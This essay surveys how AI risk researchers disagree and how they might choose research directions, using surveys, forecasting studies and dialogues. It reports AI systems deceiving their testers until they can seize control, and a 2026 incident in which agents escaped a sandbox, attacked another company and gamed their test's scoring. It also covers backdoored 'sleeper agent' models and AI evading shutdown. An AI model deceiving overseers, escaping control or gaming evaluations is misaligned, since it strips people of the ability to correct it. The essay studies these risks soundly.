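# How researchers who disagree about AI risk should choose and combine research directions

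## What researchers disagree about and why it affects their choice of work

AI risk researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. They include computer scientists, economists, lawyers and philosophers, some of whom work at the companies that build the most capable systems. They disagree about where the danger comes from. Each has a model of AI risk, an account of how a catastrophe would happen and what would stop it, which makes some research seem urgent and other research seem irrelevant. The field has limited people and money, so it has to decide how to handle this disagreement.

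### Three models of AI risk

Many of these models exist mainly in conversation, so interviews are a good way to learn about them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean could find nobody available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential organisation that many interviewees criticised, so his counts show which views specialists held, but not how common those views were. The positions fall roughly into a takeover model, a repair model and a structural model.

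In the takeover model, someone builds a capable system whose goals differ from its operator's. More power helps with almost any goal, so the system has reason to seize control, and to behave well until it can, since its operators would otherwise alter it. Seven of McLean's interviewees accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it. Adam Gleave thought the system need not even be superhuman: a thousand tireless copies of someone like himself would far outnumber the team behind the Stuxnet computer worm, which he put at 100 people at most. Because they believe nobody gets a second attempt, people who hold this model want ways to establish what a system is aiming at before anyone releases it. They may also want more time, and they value institutional reform if it slows development or forces testing. They think a fix that makes today's chatbots behave better proves little, because a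 deceptive system would behave well under test too. Evan Hubinger, who regarded deception as the main danger, could hardly imagine success without interpretability, the reverse-engineering of what goes on inside a neural network. The worry has persisted since the interviews. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

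The repair model treats AI more like other engineering. On this view, systems will have faults, but developers will find them while the damage is still limited and learn from each generation how to build the next. One premise comes from Alex Turner, who told McLean that language models had not turned out to be literal-minded genies, since users who type a few words usually get what they had in mind. Turner thought a takeover was possible, but only if a human ordered it. The repair model favors work on existing systems, such as safety tests and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems whose output people cannot check unaided). Ajeya Cotra described a best case for testing, in which testers see from the trend at GPT-4 that GPT-7 will be dangerous, and the developer has already written down what it will do at that point. People who hold this view tend to distrust theory about systems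 nobody has built. Turner opposed a pause in development because he thought the technical fears behind it were baseless. Supporters of the repair model can accept structural worries without changing their own work, since a reliable system is useful under almost any institutions.

In the structural model, harm builds up as firms and states compete, hand decisions to machines and lose the ability to take them back, even if no single system turns against people. David Krueger blamed the world's inability to coordinate, and pointed to climate change, where decades of scientific consensus had not produced effective joint action. Gillian Hadfield imagined AI systems spreading through banking and law without reliably following social and legal rules, until people withdrew their trust as depositors do in a bank run. Nora Belrose feared that poor people would no longer be able to count on their labour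 for a minimum income; she gave permanent extreme inequality caused by AI about a 5% chance and an AI takeover about 1%. On this model, the useful research concerns governance, competition and who controls the technology. Technical work on obedience looks incomplete at best, because a perfectly obedient system does little for people it was not built to obey. Such work might also speed up the handover of decisions by making delegation feel safe.

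Few people hold only one of these models. Krueger expected failed coordination to end in something very like the takeover model's out-of-control system, and in 2026 he was still warning in the Los Angeles Times that society is handing AI more and more power. The structural model has also become mainstream among experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds) of 272 experts on 24 risks. The experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even if governments and firms took pragmatic precautions, and those five included power centralization and inequality as well as weapons and dangerous capabilities. However, the study set the threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of the permanent ruin that McLean's interviewees had in mind.

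### How far apart they are

Larger surveys measure how worried people are but give much less information about why. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. Its fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and uses answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, which suggests that a minority gave much higher answers. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the leading AI companies are probably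 underrepresented because they now publish less.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts and of "superforecasters" with strong records in prediction, gets lower numbers from a different question. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the event is a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians from late spring 2026:

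| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

AI Impacts' respondents gave its question about extinction twice the probability that the panel's experts gave to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, although extinction should be less likely because it is far worse. The samples and deadlines differ, but AI Impacts' question also counted permanent loss of power without mass death, an outcome that the structural model emphasises and a death count leaves out.

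Medians hide much of the disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half the variation in the institute's expert forecasts to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Some staff at the companies give estimates far above either median. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half in an interview with the non-profit Palisade Research, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and does not claim that they are typical.

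Researchers can't choose what to work on from these percentages alone. Belrose's two estimates add up to about 6%, most of it from inequality, so she favoured open-source AI, which would let everybody own a system. Someone who also arrived at 6%, but from the fear that terrorists would misuse freely available models, would oppose open-source AI. Their crux, the claim that causes their disagreement, is the source of the danger, yet they would appear to agree in a survey that recorded only totals. Agreement about policy can hide similar differences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most capable systems. People can want that for reasons that would lead them to work in quite different laboratories.

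### Whose belief is it?

Another difficulty in reading such numbers involves the distinction between inside views and deference. An inside view is a belief someone holds because she can follow the reasons for it herself. For example, an engineer who has watched a system cheat on her test, and can trace how its training rewarded cheating, has an inside view that this kind of training is dangerous. (Forecasters use the phrase differently, for a judgement made without looking at how often similar things have happened.) Deference is believing something because people you trust believe it. A new student may work on interpretability only because her supervisor thinks deception is the main threat.

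Most people form their beliefs partly by reasoning for themselves and partly by deferring to others. Suppose a researcher's independent impression, meaning what she would believe before allowing for the fact that others disagree, is a 40% chance of catastrophe. A colleague's independent impression is 10%. If she gives his view the same weight as her own, her overall belief becomes (40 + 10) / 2 = 25%. If he does the same, he also arrives at 25%, and their 30-point disagreement disappears although neither has heard a new argument. McLean tried to avoid this problem by asking his interviewees to answer from their own internal picture and not to defer. If a survey doesn't separate independent impressions from overall beliefs, readers can't tell how much of the agreement in it comes from reasoning and how much from deference.

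Researchers also differ in their conceptual frameworks, the sets of concepts they use to describe the problem (the literature often calls these ontologies). For example, many ask whether a system's goals match its operator's, but Hadfield asks whether it has "normative competence", the ability to learn a society's rules and follow them. A system that obediently helps its operator commit fraud can do well by the first standard and badly by Hadfield's.

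### Different answers and different pictures

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a draft that had not yet been peer reviewed, distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. The more familiar kind is divergence, in which two people give different answers to the same question. If A and B assign probabilities to a statement S, their divergence is |P_A(S) − P_B(S)|, which was 0.3 for the two colleagues above before they compromised. The other kind is misalignment, which here means that people represent the subject differently, though in AI safety it usually means that a system has the wrong goals. A psychologist can measure it by asking each person how similar various pairs of things are and comparing the patterns in their answers. Suppose the things are a system that deceives its testers, a system that prescribes the wrong dose, and a bank that hands all its lending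 decisions to software. Someone with the repair model would group the deception and the wrong dose together as faults to fix, while someone with the takeover model would set the deception apart from the other two.

Either kind of disagreement can occur without the other. Early astronomers disagreed about whether the sun or the earth was at the centre, but both sides made much the same predictions about where the planets would appear. The same evidence could also confirm both views. The stars look equally large all year, as expected if the earth stood still among nearby stars, or if it moved but the stars were immensely far away.

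An incident in July 2026 can likewise leave people with any of the three views of AI risk more confident than before. During a cybersecurity test, agents built by OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that outside investigators found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and some 700 joining the attack, mainly to discover how the test was scored so that they could game it. People who hold the takeover model can see systems that worked together towards an end nobody authorised. Under the repair model, the causes were poor isolation and a badly chosen reward, which investigators found and developers can fix. The structural reading is that companies in a race were testing dangerous systems on their own terms.

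As Oktar and colleagues acknowledge, more data will settle such a dispute only where the models predict different things. The astronomers could wait for better telescopes to provide that data. Waiting is a problem for the takeover model, because the observation that would most clearly distinguish it from the others, a system that behaves well until it no longer has to, might come too late to act on.

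Some researchers reject the survey questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read through AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part because he thought the questions already assumed the outlook of those who fear extinction. The survey's averages therefore leave out his disagreement. Researchers raise different concerns when they answer in their own words. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder of several thousand open-ended responses found their worries more varied and more immediate than extinction. Wording also affects the answers of researchers who accept the questions. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' respondents gave an even chance of machines outperforming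 people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2098. That 56-year gap is about three times as long as the shift in the first date since the 2016 survey.

### Four levels at which research can be plural

Pluralism is the policy of pursuing several lines of research at once. Researchers can differ in their methods, their answers or their whole picture of the problem, so it matters which of these a pluralist policy varies. Adam Shimi, who studied how alignment research makes progress, distinguishes four levels of pluralism and offers a test for when each is worthwhile, based on how the available evidence is scattered.

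1. One researcher's methods. A single person who studies deception might combine experiments on a model's behaviour, inspection of its internal workings and analogies with human fraud.
2. Approaches to one formulation of the problem. If the task is to detect deception in a language model before release, one team can work on interpretability while another builds tests that look only at behaviour.
3. Formulations of the problem. Shimi's own examples are "prosaic" alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will come from methods like today's, and a version that assumes AI will work like a brain. Each fixes a good deal about what a solution would look like.
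4. The problem itself. One group tries to give AI systems the right goals, and another tries to stop a few people from using obedient systems to take power.

Shimi is wary of the last. He expects researchers with many problems to choose from to drift to the easy ones, and in his view alignment is a problem that people have to solve, however many good papers they could write on related problems. The warning is fair, but it depends on knowing which problem is the hard and necessary one. The takeover and repair models can be read as rival formulations of a single problem, how to keep a capable system from doing harm. The structural model describes a different problem, and people who hold it could use Shimi's warning to argue that technical work on a well-defined machine may be a comfortable way to avoid the harder political work.

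Three disputes follow about what a community so divided should do:

1. Should researchers try to settle their disagreement before they divide up the work, or does the community do better if its members keep several independent models?
2. What, if anything, justifies spreading people and money over many research directions instead of concentrating them on the most promising?
3. When two groups describe the problem in incompatible concepts, should they translate their frameworks into one another or develop them apart?

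## The case for settling the disagreement first, and how far attempts have got

If AI systems never hide their goals, a team that spends five years learning to detect hidden goals will achieve little. If some systems do hide them, a developer may release a dangerous one because it passed every behavioural test, and the people who wrote those tests will have made things worse. A community that funds both kinds of work is probably wasting part of its money without knowing which part. The obvious remedy is to find out who is right before dividing up the work.

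### Why the field may not correct itself

Many sciences settle such questions without any special effort. Classical mechanics gave wrong answers about black-body radiation and the photoelectric effect, so physicists gave it up at small scales. *Disagreements about Alignment*, a 2022 essay, uses this example to suggest that AI safety may lack a similar way to correct itself. The essay separates "rowing", which is work within a framework, from "steering", which is work on whether the framework is sound. In physics, people who row end up steering, because their experiments expose a bad framework. But rival plans for aligning AI as capable as people differ mainly in their predictions about systems that nobody had built when the essay was written, and developers may get only one attempt.

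How serious this is depends on how much we can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones. At one extreme, a method that works on today's systems will work on their successors, and alignment is an ordinary science. At the other, success today is no evidence about whether a method will work later. The author places researchers between these extremes and points out that an optimist could announce she had solved the problem on evidence that a pessimist considers worthless.

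More work within a framework won't settle the disagreement. Some theorists prove "selection theorems", which describe the kind of agent that a given selection pressure will produce in a given environment. They could prove many more without learning whether their idealised environment resembles the training of a real model, so somebody has to check that separately. Stuart Armstrong did this kind of work when he argued that an observer can attribute any values to a human being, which undercut plans for AI to infer people's values from their behaviour.

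The author wants researchers to agree on whether a given agenda, if it succeeded, would help to align a very capable system. They need not agree on which agenda is best, and the author also recommends inventing new ones. This limited agreement is a sensible target, and researchers can now test their assumptions on much more capable systems than they could in 2022. However, good behaviour in tests still won't reassure people who hold the takeover model.

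### When rational people must agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to imply that lasting disagreement is always a fault. It concerns two people with a common prior, meaning that they gave every possibility the same probability before either saw any evidence. Each then sees private evidence and updates correctly. Their new probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

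To prove this, let M be the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between them. M divides into parts, one for each body of evidence she might have seen. Her probability a for the event E is common knowledge, so it is the same in every part, and averaging over the parts gives P(E | M) = a. The same reasoning about his evidence gives P(E | M) = b. They share the prior P, so a = b.

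Researchers who exchange probability estimates can reach agreement because each estimate gives the other person evidence. For example, two researchers both start with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model has a hidden goal. Each runs a separate test, which raises an alarm for 80% of models with a hidden goal and 20% of models without one. The first researcher's test raises the alarm, so her odds rise to 1 to 1 (50%). The second researcher's test does not, so his odds fall to 1 to 16 (about 6%). When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel, so both researchers return to 20%, whereas splitting the difference would have given 28%.

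Suppose he had started at 0.1%. They exchange results as before, and she ends at 20% while he ends at 0.1%. Discussing the tests further is useless because they already disagreed before running them.

The theorem's conditions rarely hold in practice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and notes that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. Both problems affect AI researchers. The sceptics and worried people studied by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) had different priors. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried people started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out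 less intelligent ones. Researchers' stated estimates also mix their own reasoning with deference to others, so a listener can't infer the evidence behind them. The theorem also assumes that each person trusts the other to reason correctly, but the two camps in that study mostly did not.

So two researchers can disagree without being irrational. But if they have been open with each other and still disagree, different evidence can't explain it. One of the conditions has failed, and it is worth finding out which.

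### Deferring instead of settling

In his 2017 essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has also worked on biosecurity, proposed a way to form beliefs without first settling the disagreement. He starts with two equally able people who have equally good evidence and disagree. An onlooker would have no reason to favour either, and Lewis argues that the two people have no reason to favour themselves, since each person's own reasoning feels sound to them. A researcher should therefore count her own view as one among many. If she gives a catastrophe a 40% chance and nine equally good judges average 10%, her overall belief should be (40 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 13%. She may still report her 40% in discussion, where other people can use it, but she should act on 13%.

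The main reply is that somebody has to choose the nine judges. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book from the same year. He argued that whole professions can be predictably wrong when nobody in them gains from being right, and that an outsider who can see why doesn't have to defer to them. AI risk is a hard case for modesty because each candidate group has an obvious defect. Machine learning researchers know the systems, but many have spent little time thinking about catastrophe. Many alignment researchers, who have spent years on it, chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolve within two years. If the nine judges are alignment researchers whose estimates average 30%, the same calculation gives 31% instead of 13%.

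A defender of modesty can reply that she wants to break people's habit of choosing judges who agree with them. That's fair, but it leaves open whom to choose. And agreeing on the judges wouldn't show whether AI systems hide their goals.

### How to find the source of a disagreement

Researchers who want to resolve the disagreement usually look for cruxes. Suppose Ana wants to fund interpretability and Ben wants to fund tests of behaviour. Each writes down the claims that would change their mind. Ana would switch if safety training reliably removed hidden goals, and Ben would switch if it did not, so they share a crux. They then restate the crux as something they can observe, agree in advance what each result would mean, and check it.

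Hubinger and colleagues ran roughly this experiment in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper. They trained language models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared, then applied standard safety training, and the misbehaviour persisted. Ben might change his mind, or he might object that the experimenters had planted the behaviour and that ordinary training would never produce it. He and Ana would then have a new crux and start again. Each round of this method narrows the disagreement, but there is no guarantee of how many rounds it will take.

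Rosenberg and colleagues found a way to measure how good a crux is. They weight each change of mind by its probability, because a discovery that would transform someone's view is still a poor crux if she thinks it will almost certainly not happen. In their example, Alice gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate would rise to 28%, and if not, it would fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these must average out to her present estimate (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20). By the study's standards this is a good crux for Alice, yet it would give her only about 2% of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens. By the same averaging rule, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will ever rise above 1%.

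The alignment researcher John Wentworth prefers to look for what he calls a delta, the smallest change to his own model of the world that would make it produce the other person's conclusions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he compares two people's models to two copies of a computer program that are identical except that one parameter is 5 in one copy and 0.3 in the other. The two copies' outputs may differ almost everywhere, so arguing over the outputs one at a time is hopeless.

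Wentworth's guess about Yudkowsky concerned the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will form roughly the same concepts. Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is mostly true, but he set it to false in his own model and worked out the consequences. If human concepts can't be translated faithfully into an AI's internal language, nobody can reliably give the AI human values, or even instructions that it will understand as people meant them. Interpretability would yield rough correlations at best. An AI that wanted to keep "humans" around might keep something that people wouldn't recognise as human. With this change alone, a 99% chance of doom seemed reasonable to him. He gave Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about the hypothesis, which on its own adds roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to Wentworth's estimate of doom.

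Yudkowsky then replied in the comments. He expected an AI to think about electrons in ways we would recognise, about actions in less familiar ways, and in stranger ways still about concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". He also doubted that current methods could point an AI in any intended direction, even with a good translation, and guessed that this doubt explained more of the disagreement. Wentworth answered that he shared the doubt and that his hopes rested on other methods. In a few paragraphs they had found a shared belief and learned that the first guess at the delta was incomplete. The exchange also shows the danger of working out a delta alone, since many different changes to Wentworth's model would produce a 99% chance of doom, and only Yudkowsky could say whether this was the right one.

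Argument maps show the whole chain of reasoning behind a conclusion. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram connecting disputed hypotheses about AI to the research agendas that depend on them. A later project, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, tried to turn such diagrams into calculations. In this approach, a researcher breaks a question into claims, draws arrows from each claim to whatever it supports, assigns conditional probabilities, and uses software to compute the result. Readers can then enter their own numbers and see which ones affect the result.

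People also disagree about which map to draw. One participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study noticed that sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people list the things that must all go right for it to survive. If each list has four items and every item has a 50% chance, the sceptic's map gives a 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% chance of extinction. The worried person's map gives a 6% chance of survival, and so a 94% chance of extinction. Both people gave every item the same probability, so they can't find out why they disagree by comparing those probabilities.

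### The dialogues of 2021

In the autumn of 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute arranged long written conversations between Yudkowsky and several less pessimistic researchers, and published them almost in full. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, hoped that AI could do useful scientific work without becoming the kind of agent that pursues its own goals. Yudkowsky replied that any system able to find a plan powerful enough to save the world must be very good at searching for whatever works, and that this searching is what makes it dangerous. Ngo asked which predictions the underlying theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky thought the theory should be judged by how much it explained, and compared doubting it to proposing a perpetual motion machine. Neither gave up his main position, but they discovered that they disagreed about the broader question of what makes a theory trustworthy.

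The conversation with Paul Christiano was about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought the economy might look fairly ordinary until very near the end. They had trouble finding bets because both expected much the same in the near future. They eventually settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

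Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, so the question seems to have been resolved in Yudkowsky's favour. He had given this result at least twice the probability that the other forecaster had, so a spectator who had been evenly divided between the two forecasts should now favour his by about two to one. This is progress in an argument that had looked endless, but it concerns how fast machines improve at mathematics, and only indirectly whether the wider world will change suddenly. Rosenberg and colleagues record that other forecasters had also expected slower progress. In a 2022 tournament, experts predicted the first gold medal in 2030 and superforecasters predicted it in 2035.

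### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

At the end of that tournament, the AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. Critics suggested that the two groups had hardly engaged with each other, or that the wrong experts had taken part. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds.

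Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, found largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and held about 35 moderated one-hour calls, in which a member of each camp had to summarise the other's view. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best of these into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

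The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. These were the median answers to it and to some related questions:

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
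| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| A severe harm from AI, 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| A severe harm from AI, 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |

The two camps barely changed their forecasts, and little of the change came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned camp was 2.4%, so the two ranges still did not overlap.

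The most effective crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. It was the best available question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues work through one pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

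1. Blake, a sceptic, gives a catastrophe a 0.20% chance and Yael gives it 22.9%, so they differ by 22.7 points.
2. If the evaluators find these abilities, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. They then differ by about 30.3 points, more than before.
3. If the evaluators don't find them, Blake goes to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, a difference of 19.2 points.
4. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The study combines these, by way of the odds, into 22.2%.
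5. The gap that they should expect is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The best crux therefore closes about one point of a gap of nearly 23, or 5.35% of the gap on the study's logarithmic measure. Ten such questions would still leave about 60% of the gap (0.95¹⁰), even if none overlapped. Most of the expected convergence comes from worried people becoming less worried if nothing happens by 2030, rather than from both sides moving equally.

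Some facts would drive the camps further apart. The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The answer would make no difference to the median sceptic. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants were treating these changes of mind as signs of new evidence, not just planning to follow the crowd. Even so, each camp expected to learn much more from its own kind of expert. Lewis's advice to defer would not have brought them together, because they disagreed about whom to defer to.

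The bottom rows of the table are more hopeful because the two groups' estimates are closer. The median estimate of the total probability of severe harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing, was 30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI might do harm. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Knowing this is more useful for choosing research than knowing each group's estimate of extinction, since a person who expects the danger in the 23rd century has time to wait for better tools.

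The forecasts behind these figures are unstable. Participants considered twice how likely they would think a catastrophe was if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37%. After about an hour on a fuller version of the question, the figure was 17%. This was lower than the forecast that didn't assume the deaths, perhaps because such events might frighten governments into action. If more time can reverse the direction of a crux, the crux may be a poor guide to how people will really respond.

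### Rival camps in 2025

The best-known recent exchange began with two forecasts published in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, describes AI that automates AI research and then rapidly transforms the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual change like that brought by earlier inventions. Members of the two teams debated several times. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and says this will make the other side's claims about AI's limits irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan were not hopeful about compromise either. A guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, has one section on why a middle ground is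 hard to find and another on why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand the other.

In November 2025 the two teams nevertheless published a joint text, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It restates their disagreement about the next decade, but both teams agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet and could still be failing at routine tasks in 2029. They also agree that alignment remains unsolved, so developers can't rely on training alone to make a system safe. In their shared view, AI should not control critical systems on its own, developers should be open about their work and accept independent audits, and governments should be able to track progress and prevent AI from improving itself unobserved.

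The teams got a better result than the 2023 study by looking for policies that make sense on either side of their main crux, rather than trying to resolve it. This approach may be enough for legislation, but it helps less with choosing research. Both camps can support audits while disagreeing about whether auditors should look for a system that is hiding its intentions or one that makes ordinary mistakes.

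### Too short, or the wrong people?

People who still want to settle the disagreement first can argue that nobody has properly tried it. Eight weeks is a short time, given that some scientific disputes have taken decades. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study were generalists, and none of its main questions was about which research would help. A specialist who holds the takeover model and one who holds the repair model might get further, because they could run experiments together.

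The complaint about time is the weaker of the two. Sceptics spent more than twice as long on the study as their opponents, but their median rose by about a fifth and their opponents' fell by about a fifth. In a survey at the end, each camp could list the other's main arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation "strong" in their conclusion and "moderate" elsewhere. Moderate seems right, because a person can list an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The 2025 teams were the principal authors on both sides. They had seven months between their first publications and their joint text, and their main disagreement remained.

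Expecting either side to convert the other may be unrealistic in any case. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said the answer was complicated. Many in the last group had learned the conditions under which each theory holds. For AI safety, learning this could be more valuable than agreeing on a probability, because it would show which research suits which kind of system.

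The complaint about the participants is stronger, and researchers could test it. They could pair specialists who hold rival models, ask them which research agendas would help if successful, and give them a year and a budget to run experiments, with each pair agreeing in advance on how to interpret the results. If the pairs still disagreed as much as before, defenders of this approach could no longer blame the format.

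The end of 2030 will provide another test. Yael has said she will go to about 19% if evaluators don't find the dangerous abilities and about 30% if they do. If participants don't move as they said they would, their cruxes were not really cruxes. There is already some reason to doubt their predictions, because concerned participants often expected new policies to change their forecasts very little, yet several lowered their forecasts during the study because governments were paying attention. The question may also be hard to score. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether self-replication would include breaking into secure computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers. Blake and Yael could likewise accept every fact about the attack on Hugging Face and still disagree about whether it counts.

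## The case for many strong and independent models

The sceptics and worried researchers who debated for eight weeks in 2023 ended almost as far apart as they began. Some people in the field would not call that a failure, because they think a research community does better when each member works out a view in detail and keeps it, even if most of those views turn out to be wrong. They therefore advise newcomers to form inside views.

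### Four reasons to think for yourself

Neel Nanda almost gave up on AI safety because of the advice to form his own views about it. He took this to mean that he had to decide alone, before he graduated, whether AI was dangerous and which research was most useful, even though the experts disagreed. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, written when he worked on interpretability at Anthropic, he revisits the advice and identifies four reasons for it.

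The obvious reason to form your own view is that you are more likely to be right, since it is easy to trust the wrong people. Nanda is unconvinced, because he thinks it is not hard to find several people who are cleverer than he is and have spent longer on a problem, and then average their views. On biosecurity he happily defers to Gregory Lewis, the advocate of epistemic modesty. Motivation matters more to him, because he struggles to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he says that people vary. The next reason is research quality, since a researcher makes many small decisions every day and needs to understand what is going on to make them well.

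His remaining reason is that independent views can improve the community's collective judgement. A newcomer may be wrong more often than the experts, but if she is wrong about different things, she may notice what they have missed. Nanda accepts this but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on it.

His doubt about the first reason is hard to answer for any one person, because a newcomer who disagrees with a good average of experts is probably mistaken. But the community's interest is different from the newcomer's, and simple arithmetic shows why.

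### What copying costs a community

Suppose five researchers must judge whether a training method produces hidden goals, and each is right 70% of the time on such yes-or-no questions. If they judge independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

If four of them copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because five votes now contain one person's evidence.

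Copying can also make people too confident. Nanda imagines working on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob would doubt Alice alone, but he sees that she and Nanda agree, so he works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three people who agree. If he starts out undecided and treats them as independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, he should be 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93% confident. But if only Alice has examined the question, he should be only 70% confident. To avoid starting such an information cascade, Nanda keeps his independent impression separate from his overall belief.

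Independence can help a group even if it makes some members less accurate, but only if they are still fairly accurate. Suppose the first researcher is an expert who is right 70% of the time, and the other four would be right only 60% of the time if they thought for themselves. If they do, each of them is right less often than if they had copied her, but the majority is right 72% of the time. This small gain disappears if the four are right less than about 59% of the time. On a question so misleading that each of the five is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right just 32% of the time.

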